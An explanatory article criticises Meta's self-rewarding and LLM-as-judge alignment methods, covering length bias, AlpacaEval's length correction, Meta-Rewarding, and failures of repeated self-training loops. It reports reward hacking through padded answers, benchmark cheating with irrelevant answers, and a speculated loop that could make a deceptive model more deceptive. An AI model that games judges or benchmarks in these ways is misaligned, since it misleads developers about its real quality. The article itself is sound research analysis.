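# Criticisms of Jason Weston's self-rewarding and LLM-as-judge approach to alignment

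## The self-rewarding method of January 2024 and the first doubts

In self-rewarding training, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, grades them, and trains on the results so that its next version more often writes the kind of answer that scored well. Researchers at Meta and New York University introduced the method in January 2024. It is a method of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and it relies on LLM-as-a-judge, the practice of prompting a large language model (LLM) to grade or compare answers. Critics have since questioned how well such judges grade, what happens when the training is repeated, and how meaningful the benchmark gains are.

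Jason Weston is the last of seven authors on the paper that introduced the method, and its corresponding author. According to Meta's page *Jason Weston*, he earned a doctorate in machine learning at Royal Holloway, University of London, and AT&T Research, previously worked at NEC Labs and Google, and is now a research scientist at Meta and a visiting professor at New York University. He held both posts in December 2025, when he gave a talk on self-improvement in language models in Columbia University's *Machine Learning and AI Seminar Series* (2025). That same month, Weston and Foerster (2025) called self-improvement "fraught with danger" in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* and argued instead for AI systems that do research together with people.

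### The argument for the method

Developers usually align a chat model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then freeze the reward model and train the chat model to produce answers it scores highly.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued that the size and quality of the human data limit how good the reward model can be, and that a frozen reward model doesn't improve along with the language model unless someone pays for more human comparisons. They also hypothesized that training only on human preferences would hold a model to roughly human level, so a superhuman model would need superhuman feedback. In their conference slides, they made the more practical point that as answers improve, people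 find them harder to judge, especially when the answers are long or need expert knowledge.

Their remedy was to have the model grade its own answers. Grading an answer is a task that a prompt can describe, so a model that gets better at following instructions might also get better at grading, and better grades would improve the next round of training. Yuan and colleagues called this "a kind of virtuous circle". The method depends on the link between the two skills, but the training does nothing directly to strengthen that link. Weston's group raised this weakness six months later in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024).

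### One iteration, step by step

The experiment began with Llama 2 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned it on human data to produce a model they called M1, which had not yet learned from its own scores. Each iteration then ran as follows.

1. The researchers draw a new prompt from a pool that another language model wrote in advance.
2. The current model writes four answers, with some randomness so that they differ.
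3. The same model grades each answer out of 5. It does so three times, because the scores vary, and the researchers take the average.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages form a preference pair, one chosen and one rejected. If the two averages are equal, the researchers discard the pair.
5. The model trains on thousands of such pairs, and the result is the next model.

M1 produced the 3,964 pairs used to train M2, and M2 produced the 6,942 used to train M3. The "three iterations" are therefore one round of ordinary fine-tuning and two of self-rewarding.

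Under the grading prompt, an answer's score is the sum of up to five points. An answer earns one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements in a useful way. The fourth point is for a direct, comprehensive and well-organised reply in the manner of an AI assistant, and the fifth is for an expert, engaging answer with nothing extraneous. No point is specifically for accuracy or safety. The same fine-tuned model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with this additive prompt, but on only 26.6% when Yuan and colleagues used a different five-point prompt that described each score as a separate grade of quality.

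Suppose the prompt is "How can I keep basil alive indoors?" and the model gives its four answers the following invented scores.

| Answer | First judgment | Second judgment | Third judgment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |

B becomes the chosen answer and C the rejected one. The method discards A and D, along with the size of the gap between B and C, which is two points. If the four averages had ranged only from 3.67 to 4.00, the best and worst answers would still have formed a pair with the same labels. A one-point change in a single judgment is enough to produce that 0.33-point gap.

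The training step uses Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised so that developers could train on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. It minimises this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad\text{where}\quad s(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

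Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen ("winning") answer and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model being trained, which has adjustable parameters $\theta$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the model before this training began. The fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become, and $s(y)$ is its logarithm. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the reference during training. Yuan and colleagues set it to 0.1.

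At the start the two models are identical, so the fraction equals 1 for both answers, its logarithm is 0, and the loss on the basil pair is $-\log\sigma(0)$, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the logarithm has risen to 2 for B and fallen to −3 for C. The difference is 5, which $\beta$ reduces to 0.5, and the loss falls to about 0.47. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and Rafailov and colleagues show that the effect is stronger for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. The formula doesn't take into account why B won, so if B scored well because it was longer, training pushes the model towards longer answers.

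The two answers in a real pair could be very similar. In one pair that Yuan and colleagues printed, both answers list the same eight tips for taking photos with a smartphone, in almost the same order. The winning answer adds only a few things, including the names of some editing apps and a closing line about the value of practice.

### Results from M1 to M3

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
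| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science questions) | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |

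The headline result was the AlpacaEval score in the first row. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark as a fixed set of 805 instructions, each answered by the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge that also runs on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. A score of 50% would mean parity with GPT-4 Turbo. M3 scored 20.44%, ahead of Claude 2 (17.19%), Gemini Pro (16.85%) and GPT-4 0613 (15.76%), which was striking for a model that had started from a few thousand human examples.

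The raw AlpacaEval win rate doesn't show how much of M3's gain over M1 came from better answers and how much from longer ones. M3's answers were more than twice as long as M1's. AlpacaEval's ranking of models closely follows that of Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But Dubois and colleagues also found that they could change a model's score substantially by asking it for more or less detail. Instructing GPT-4 0613 to give as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 15.8% to 23.2%, above M3's, without any training. The same researchers later tried to correct for length with a length-controlled win rate.

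The third row supports the virtuous circle less than it appears to. Before the model had seen any examples of grading, its agreement with human rankings was 65.1%. Training on human-ranked examples raised it to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-rewarding then added three points. Yuan and colleagues also measured agreement on answers that people had written, so the figures don't show how well the judge graded the model's own answers, which kept getting longer. Still, the judge improved slightly without any new examples of grading.

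The declines in the bottom rows are small, and M3 still beat the original Llama 2 on GSM8K and Natural Questions, though not on ARC-Challenge. Yuan and colleagues attributed the declines to training prompts that were largely unrelated to these tests, and noted that OpenAI had seen similar losses when it trained InstructGPT on human feedback. They also found little gain in mathematics and logical reasoning on AlpacaEval. They concluded that their training mainly helped the model better use what it already knew, which is a more modest claim than the one about superhuman feedback.

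The version published at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2024 adds a fourth iteration, which reached 22.97%. The gains from one iteration to the next were 5.44, 5.06 and 2.53 points. Yuan and colleagues expected saturation, the point at which further iterations stop helping.

### Where outside help remained

The method is called "self-rewarding" because the model scores its own responses, but other parts of the process came from elsewhere. The first fine-tuning used 3,200 human-written examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and 1,630 grading examples that the researchers built from the same source. An early version of the model wrote the justifications and scores for the grading examples, and the researchers kept only those in which the order of the scores matched the human ranking.

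When Yuan and colleagues left out the grading examples drawn from human data, the model often failed to give a score in the right format, and the scores it did give were mostly 4. Because of the many ties, the first round yielded only 541 usable pairs, and the resulting models improved far less.

The new prompts came from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model already trained extensively on human preferences. This is probably the least important of the dependencies, since Llama 2-Chat supplied only questions, and M1, M2 and M3 all wrote usable prompts in a small test. Anthropic's Claude 2 was used to decide when to stop each round of training. During DPO, the researchers saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare its answers on 253 validation prompts with those of the previous copy. If the model had begun to earn higher scores from itself while its answers got worse, this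 comparison might have detected it, so the published results cannot show how the loop would behave without that check.

The final evaluation included a small human test. The researchers themselves compared each model's answers to 50 instructions with those of the plain fine-tuned baseline, without knowing which model had written which answer, and decided each comparison by a majority of three votes. Later models won more often, in line with GPT-4's evaluations. Blind voting guards against favouritism, but 50 instructions is a small sample, and researchers who have spent months on a project may not judge answers as ordinary users would.

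### What the authors conceded, and the first reactions outside

Much of the later criticism starts from limitations that the preprint itself acknowledged. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* called its results preliminary and said that they came from only three iterations in a single setting, so the effect of more rounds or other models was unknown. It reported that responses grew longer, noted that longer answers tend to get higher marks, and left the matter for further study. It did not examine whether reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better, could happen in its training loop. Later experiments took up that question. Because language models supplied both the training reward and most of the evaluation, the preprint accepted that the evidence might need a closer look, even though the two judges were different models.

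Weston and his co-authors ran no safety evaluation, which is a large omission for a method presented as "self-alignment". In the ICML version, they acknowledge that safety criteria did not explicitly constrain the reward. They hoped that a judge that improved over the iterations could also come to catch harder safety problems, but they had no experiment to support this.

The AI news site The Decoder raised the benchmark problem at once, in *Meta's Self-Rewarding LLMs are designed to overcome the limitations of human feedback*. It doubted that a high AlpacaEval score meant good performance in practice, because GPT-4 as a judge favours long answers and models trained on GPT-4's own output. The second bias has little bearing here, since the training data came from people and Llama models, but the objection about length applies in full.

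A participant in an online forum about AI risk raised a different worry, speculating that a model with some deceptive tendency might generate training data that made it more deceptive, and that chance errors in grading might send later models off in strange directions, since each model learns from the grades of the one before. The participant admitted to not having thought about it much, and the 2024 experiments tested neither possibility. The concern about grading errors does fit the way the method works, though. Averaging three judgments reduces the random error in a score but not an error that all three share, and DPO trains that shared error into the model that will grade the next round.

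## Longer answers, doubtful benchmarks and the Meta-Rewarding reply

Length bias is the clearest example of an error that repeated judgments share. Even if a judge only slightly overrates longer answers, self-rewarding training can greatly change how the model writes.

### How a small length bias compounds

Suppose a model writes four equally good answers of 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 characters, and its judge adds a tenth of a point for every 100 characters. The longest answer scores only 0.3 points more than the shortest, but since the answers are otherwise equal, the longest becomes the chosen answer and the shortest the rejected one. After training on thousands of pairs with the same bias, the model writes longer answers. Its next four might run from 1,200 to 1,500 characters, and the judge will again score the longest highest.

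The method has no built-in point at which answers stop getting longer, because it compares each answer only with others to the same prompt. DPO's reference model does little to limit length, since it normally changes with each iteration and so drifts too. The grading prompt discourages padding to some extent by reserving its fifth point for answers with nothing extraneous, but M3's answers were still more than twice as long as M1's on average.

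A benchmark judge with the same bias then scores the longer answers as better. Using a different model as the benchmark judge doesn't help if both judges favor longer answers. Dubois and colleagues did not control for length in the original benchmark because human judges had shown similar biases. It became clear how far a model could exploit the automatic judge only later, as developers competed on the leaderboard.

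The problem also arises without the grading prompt used by Weston's group. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* describes a method that scores answers using the log-ratio in the DPO formula rather than a written judgment, and its developers still had to add a penalty that made long answers less likely to win.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

In April 2024, Dubois and colleagues proposed a correction. They asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's, and estimated this by fitting a logistic regression to the AlpacaEval judge's decisions:

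$$P(\text{model wins})=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\text{sd}}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The model term is the difference in general strength between the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and "sd" is the standard deviation of the difference between them. Because tanh flattens out, the first few hundred extra characters matter more than the next few hundred. The coefficient $\phi$, estimated separately for each tested model, measures how much length affects the judge's preference. The last term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions, where $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ and the two $\psi$ values are the models' sensitivities to it.

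To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions. Suppose the model and instruction terms for one instruction add up to −1 and the length term is 0.6. The predicted chance of winning is then $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%. With the length term set to zero, it is $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%.

The correction removed much of the effect of padding. When the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. On the leaderboard, proprietary models with short answers rose after the correction, and the models that fell furthest were open ones that had gone through preference training.

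No length-controlled score for the original 70B self-rewarding model appears to have been published. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* gives only raw win rates, but the scores of models with answers of similar length give some idea of how controlling for length would change them.

| Model | Average length, in characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0613 | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% |
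| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2% | 28.2% |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO (best of 16) | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Self-rewarding M3 | 2,552 | 20.4% | none found |

The baseline's answers average 2,049 characters. The correction would probably raise M1's score, because its answers are about half that long, and lower M3's, because its answers are longer. The reported rise from M1 to M3 would then shrink by an unknown amount. M3's lead over Claude 2 and GPT-4 0613 would very likely disappear.

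The corrected score has its own weaknesses. GPT-4 0613's score still varied between 21.6% and 33.8% depending on whether the prompt asked for brevity or detail. If a model's longer answers win because they contain something useful, the regression removes that advantage along with any gained from padding. It also doesn't correct other biases, such as the judge's preference for lists or for its own writing. And it changes only how researchers report results, so the judge used in the training loop remains biased.

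Dubois and colleagues' main evidence that the correction improved the benchmark was that its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, argued while introducing a rival benchmark that rank correlation can be unreliable because it ignores the uncertainty in each model's rank. Once LMSYS allowed for that uncertainty, the agreement of another benchmark, MT-Bench, with Chatbot Arena dropped from 91.3% to 22.6%. Chatbot Arena's own ranking is also open to question, since it changed when LMSYS controlled for length and formatting in *Does style matter?* (2024). A close match with Chatbot Arena therefore shows that a benchmark predicts users' votes, which partly reflect style.

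### Whether a high win rate means better alignment

Tatsu Lab warns in its documentation for *AlpacaEval* that automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy, and that the benchmark doesn't measure the risks a model could cause. It gives a similar caution about long answers on the *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Style Outweighs Substance* using Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions with a GPT-4 judge. They asked the judge to rate answers overall and on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across four judge models, the style rating had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

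Those correlations alone don't prove that judges ignore the facts, because the same judge gave all the ratings, and an answer it rates well overall may get high marks on every criterion. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers altered one model's answers and measured how much its score fell. Changing an important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%, while compressing the answers lowered it by 63% and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The comparison isn't quite even, since one wrong fact is a smaller edit than a complete change of tone, but 13% is a small penalty for a set of answers that all contain an error.

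Feuer and colleagues also assembled 19 existing tests with known correct answers into a benchmark of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They then measured the effect of adding DPO to three fine-tuned models.

| Fine-tuning data before DPO | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
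| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The judge's score rose far more than any of the other measures, and world knowledge fell each time. The original self-rewarding model similarly made a large gain on AlpacaEval and had small losses on factual questions. Feuer and colleagues didn't test self-rewarding training, though. Their preference data came from an existing dataset, their models were small, and they studied only one benchmark with an LLM judge. Their claim that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of alignment is also stronger than some of their own evidence supports. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard's correlations with two conventional benchmarks were weak but not zero, at 0.40 and 0.51. Human votes on Chatbot Arena correlated only somewhat better with the same benchmarks, at 0.68 and 0.65.

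*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that answers unrelated to the question can also score highly on AlpacaEval and similar benchmarks. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence of alignment.

### The first reply: ask for a length

Weston's group took up the length problem in June 2024. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many prompts have no correct length. A question about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on who is asking and on what device. The paper therefore argues that a length penalty "does not fix the problem at its source", and that it is better to state a limit in the prompt and test whether the model keeps to it.

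The researchers added a word limit to each of 802 AlpacaEval prompts, set at the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. An answer over the limit lost automatically. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49.3% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 37.0%, so leading commercial models also padded their answers.

To train a model to obey length limits, the researchers added limits to existing preference pairs. If people preferred a 200-word answer to a 120-word one, the longer answer still wins under a 210-word limit but loses under a 150-word limit, so the model learns to put the limit ahead of the usual preference. After this training, a Llama 2 70B model broke the limit on 7.1% of prompts, compared with 65.8% after ordinary DPO, and its win rate under the new rules rose from 4.6% to 13.6%. Part of that rise follows directly from the rule that overlong answers lose.

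The training also largely preserved performance on ordinary prompts, though less consistently than the claim of "no performance degradation" suggests. One of the four models, built on Llama 2 70B Chat, had a length-controlled win rate of 20.5%, compared with 23.3% with ordinary DPO.

This work answers the criticism of self-rewarding training only indirectly, because the preference pairs came from human rankings and the experiments had no repeated loop in which a judge's bias could build up. It also supported criticism of the benchmarks, since the researchers moved one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29% by varying only the requested length. Models still did not keep to requested lengths reliably in 2025, when *LIFEBench* found that most could follow moderate limits but struggled with very short or very long ones.

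### Meta-Rewarding

The second reply, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (July 2024), changes the training loop. It adds a length rule to the selection of preference pairs and gives the model a third role, as a "meta-judge" that compares its own judgments.

The length rule treats answers with similar scores as equally good. The researchers set a tolerance between 0 and 1, as a fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If scores run from 3 to 5 and the tolerance is 0.4, the margin is 0.8 points, so the chosen answer is the shortest one scoring at least 4.2 and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring at most 3.8. The invented example below has seven answers, the number the model wrote for each prompt.

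| Answer | Average score | Length, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 2,600 |
| B | 4.6 | 2,100 |
| C | 4.3 | 1,500 |
| D | 4.0 | 1,200 |
| E | 3.7 | 2,300 |
| F | 3.2 | 1,700 |
| G | 3.0 | 900 |

The original method would train the model to prefer A to G, which is 1,700 characters shorter. Under the new rule, the model learns from C and E instead, and the better answer is 800 characters shorter. The label is less certain, though, because the gap in scores shrinks from 2 points to 0.6.

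The meta-judge is meant to improve the grading. For each prompt, the researchers take the answer whose 11 judgments vary most in score. Acting as the meta-judge, the model compares these judgments two at a time and decides which one applies the grading prompt more accurately. It makes each comparison in both orders, because it might favour whichever judgment comes first. The researchers convert the results into ratings like those used in chess, then form a preference pair from the highest- and lowest-rated judgments. The model trains on these pairs together with the usual pairs of answers. The meta-judge also had a length bias, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the winning judgment was too long.

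They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained to follow instructions, and first fine-tuned it on the grading examples from the original project. They then trained it for four iterations on data it had scored itself.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 22.6% | 1,899 |
| After fine-tuning on grading examples | 25.5% | 25.1% | 1,943 |
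| Self-rewarding with length rule, iteration 4 | 35.5% | 35.4% | 2,005 |
| Meta-Rewarding, iteration 4 | 39.4% | 39.5% | 2,003 |

This is a substantial answer to the charge that self-rewarding gains come only from longer answers. Even without the meta-judge, self-rewarding training added ten points to the length-controlled win rate while answers grew by about 3%. The researchers also tried a much larger external reward model, Starling-RM-34B, in one iteration. It produced a length-controlled win rate of 24.6%, against 27.9% for Meta-Rewarding, and they suspected that it too had a length bias.

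The experiment provides less evidence about how well the length rule works. According to the appendix of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the self-rewarding comparison ran with a tolerance of 0 for its first three iterations, which switches the rule off. The only other restraint on length was a filter in the first iteration that removed pairs whose chosen answer exceeded 2,500 characters. Yet answers stayed just under 2,000 characters throughout. One possible reason is that this model already wrote answers about as long as the AlpacaEval baseline's, whereas the original M1's were about half that length. The rule may therefore never have been tested against the kind of growth seen in the original experiment.

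Raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.3 in the fourth self-rewarding iteration shortened the average answer from 2,063 to 1,806 characters. It also lowered the raw win rate from 36.1% to 32.0%, although the length-controlled rate rose slightly, from 34.7% to 35.8%. The more concise model would therefore have seemed worse to anyone who saw only the raw win rate.

Correcting for length can also go too far. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five external reward models a choice between a wrong answer to a mathematics problem and a correct one that was either concise or padded. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The study tested external reward models rather than LLM judges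 grading their own work, but a rule that always picks the shortest acceptable answer could carry a similar risk.

### What Meta-Rewarding left open

Meta-Rewarding's four-point lead over self-rewarding is weaker evidence for the meta-judge than it first appears. Meta-Rewarding used tolerances of 0.32 to 0.4 from the second iteration on, while self-rewarding never used one above 0.1 in its main run. The lead was only 0.6 points after the third iteration and grew to 4.0 in the fourth, when the researchers were no longer training the model on pairs of judgments. The different tolerances probably don't explain the whole lead, since self-rewarding with a tolerance of 0.3 still reached only 35.8%. But on Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

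The researchers stopped training the judge after two iterations because the meta-judge had developed strong biases. It preferred the judgment with the higher score 63.0% of the time in the first iteration and 97.7% in the second. When two judgments gave the same score, the share of cases in which it chose the one in first position rose from 47.8% to 87.8%. Training on its choices pushed the judge's average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish a good answer from a better one. Adding a meta-judge to check the judge therefore left the same weakness, since nobody was checking the meta-judge.

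Whether the judge became more accurate depends on the test. On 170 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had already ranked, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 fell from 56.5% after the first iteration to 53.0% after the fourth under self-rewarding without the meta-judge, and rose from 56.5% to 57.4% under Meta-Rewarding. The 3.5-point drop is about six pairs, and the figures fluctuated between iterations, so this is weak evidence of decline. In a second test, the judge picked its own best and worst answers and GPT-4 checked the order. Both methods improved on this test and ended with almost the same agreement, 64.4% and 64.5%. This test is closer to what the judge does in training, and the meta-judge gave no lasting advantage on it.

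GPT-4 also judged all three benchmarks used to measure answer quality, so a model that learned GPT-4's preferences would do well on both those benchmarks and the agreement tests. The only outside check was a set of human rankings of human-written answers. Agreement with these rankings was 62.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any of this training, rose to 66.6% after two iterations of Meta-Rewarding, and fell to 63.0% after the fourth. The *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* preprint acknowledged that the improvement was "not sustained" and suggested that the model's own answers had drifted too far from the human ones. The version published in November 2025 omits this admission.

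## Accumulating errors and fading signals over repeated rounds

Weston's group ran its loops for only a few rounds. From October 2024, other groups ran similar loops, some for longer, and looked for reasons they fail. They described three problems. Wrong labels can build up from one round to the next. The chosen and rejected answers can become so alike that the model has little left to learn from them. And a model can end up giving the same answer to every question, if that earns the most reward.

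### Errors that build up

Self-rewarding training pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers even when all of them are about equally good, and DPO then treats that preference as certain. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argued in *CREAM* that this teaches the model distinctions that don't exist. The same model then scores the next round's answers, so the mistakes carry over.

Their remedy, also called CREAM, trusts a ranking less when two successive models disagree about it. Both models rank the same five answers, which make ten possible pairs. If they agree on the order of seven pairs, the agreement rate $C$ is 0.7. (The paper derives $C$ from Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how well two rankings match.) The researchers average $C$ over all prompts and use it to blend two versions of the DPO loss:

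$$L_{\text{CREAM}} = C\,L(y_w,y_l) + (1-C)\,L(y_l,y_w)$$

The second term is the same loss with the labels swapped. Ordinary DPO keeps pushing the model's implied probability that the chosen answer is better towards 100%. With $C$ at 0.7, the push stops at 70%.

Unlike the original method, the main experiments used no judge prompt. Each answer's score was the logarithm of how much more likely the current model was to write it than the starting model had been. Wang and colleagues considered models of about 7 billion parameters too weak to grade answers through a prompt, though they tested that version too. They also used short-answer tasks, consisting of four sets of multiple-choice questions and the GSM8K mathematics problems, rather than open-ended requests. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

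| Model and training method | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, self-rewarding | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Llama-2 7B, CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| Llama-2 13B, self-rewarding | 55.41 | 54.88 | 49.33 |
| Llama-2 13B, CREAM | 55.41 | 56.11 | 57.46 |
| Llama-3, self-rewarding | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| Llama-3, self-rewarding with a judge prompt | 80.24 | 77.62 | 77.17 |

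Llama-3, the stronger model, also declined under self-rewarding, but only after M3, where this table stops. When the researchers continued to M6, its accuracy fell to 79.32, 75.55 and finally 68.59%, while CREAM ended at 82.73%. The original experiment and most of its successors stopped after three or four iterations, so they would have missed a decline this late.

The judge-prompt version, the closest to what Weston's group did, lost accuracy in the first round. It is still not a close replication, because the model was much smaller than the original 70B one and the fine-tuning data came from Open Assistant conversations, with no mention of the grading examples that the original experiment needed.

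Another comparison provides the best evidence that bad labels caused the decline. The same loop raised Llama-2 7B to 59.35% when an external reward model, helped by the tasks' correct answers, chose the pairs, so repetition alone doesn't explain the decline.

The evidence for CREAM's own explanation is weaker. A version with a fixed, hand-picked value of $C$ reached 49.95% on Llama-2 7B, so nearly all of the protection came from keeping the model less certain, regardless of how much its successive versions agreed. On Llama-3, measuring the agreement added about two points. But the average agreement in the first round was only 0.39, so the loss gave more weight to the swapped labels than to the original ones. Wang and colleagues thought this acceptable. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points in that round, but it also rose by 0.8 points under plain self-rewarding, which used only the original labels.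 If both helped, the labels in that round can't have carried much information.

Agreement between successive models is also an imperfect test of accuracy, because the later model was trained on the earlier one's labels. If both overrate long answers, they will agree, and CREAM will treat their shared rankings as reliable.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that two reward signals within a single model often conflict. They trained Mistral-7B with a judge prompt, then compared the judge's preferences with those implied by the DPO log-ratio. The two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. One of them must be wrong on each of those pairs, so their error rates add up to roughly 50% or more. The proposed remedy, SCIR, trains the two signals to agree and uses only the pairs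 on which they do.

The same study supports the earlier criticism about length. Between the first and third iterations of ordinary self-rewarding, an instruction-tuned Mistral model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 26.09% to 28.44%, but its length-controlled win rate fell from 26.74% to 24.01% and its answers grew by half.

### Answers that become too alike

Even accurate labels may stop being useful. The same model writes the chosen and the rejected answer, so as it improves, its worst answers improve along with its best. A different team, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used the gradient of the DPO loss to show why this could stall learning. The gradient determines how each training step changes the model's parameters:

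$$\nabla_\theta L=-\beta\,\underbrace{\Big(1-\sigma\big(\beta[s(y_w)-s(y_l)]\big)\Big)}_{\text{size of the correction}}\;\underbrace{\Big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big)}_{\text{direction of the correction}}$$

The first bracket lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5, when the model is identical to its reference. The second bracket combines a change that makes the chosen answer more likely with one that makes the rejected answer less likely. These changes would cancel exactly if the two answers were identical, and they mostly cancel when the answers are nearly identical, like the two lists of smartphone photography tips from the original paper, so the model has little to learn from such pairs.

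Wang and colleagues prove that the second bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. This is only an upper limit, and the constant can differ from pair to pair. The proof also assumes that text varies smoothly, although text consists of separate words. It shows that the gradient vanishes as the representations merge, but not how weak the gradient is at the similarity found in practice. They call the outcome "collapse", but a vanishing gradient would leave the model unchanged, which is closer to saturation.

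To measure the effect, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B for four iterations and had GPT-4o-mini score every chosen and rejected answer. The gap between the chosen and rejected scores shrank ninefold. Meta-Rewarding had also lost contrast between answers, because its judge began giving nearly all of them close to full marks.

The proposed remedy takes the two answers from different stages of training. The rejected answer comes from the initial model if its worst answer scores lower than the current model's worst. For the chosen answer, the researchers train a temporary "future" model and use its best answer if the current model scores that answer above its own best. This extra training roughly doubles the computation per iteration, so they compared two iterations of the new method with four of the old one. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates in per cent, with GPT-4o as the judge.

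| Model and measure | Start | Self-rewarding, iterations 1 to 4 | Temporal method, iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, raw | 5.96 | 10.99, 15.71, 17.08, 19.69 | 29.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, length-controlled | 8.73 | 13.29, 17.00, 17.54, 19.92 | 27.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, raw | 12.80 | 22.92, 28.20, 29.88, 32.91 | 33.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, length-controlled | 19.96 | 29.42, 33.51, 33.14, 35.57 | 38.70 |

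The remedy greatly improved the 8B model, and the gain remained after correcting for length. Most of the gain came from how the remedy handled rejected answers. A version without the future model reached a raw win rate of 29.06%, though it needed four iterations.

The table also contains the best evidence that the signal had not disappeared. Ordinary self-rewarding was still improving in its fourth iteration, and on raw win rate both models gained more in the fourth than in the third. The score gap had shrunk ninefold but evidently still provided enough contrast to learn from. At 70B, the size used in the original experiment, the two methods finished less than a point apart on raw win rate and about three points apart after length control. The fading signal may therefore be mainly a problem for smaller models, although the study tested only one model of the larger size.

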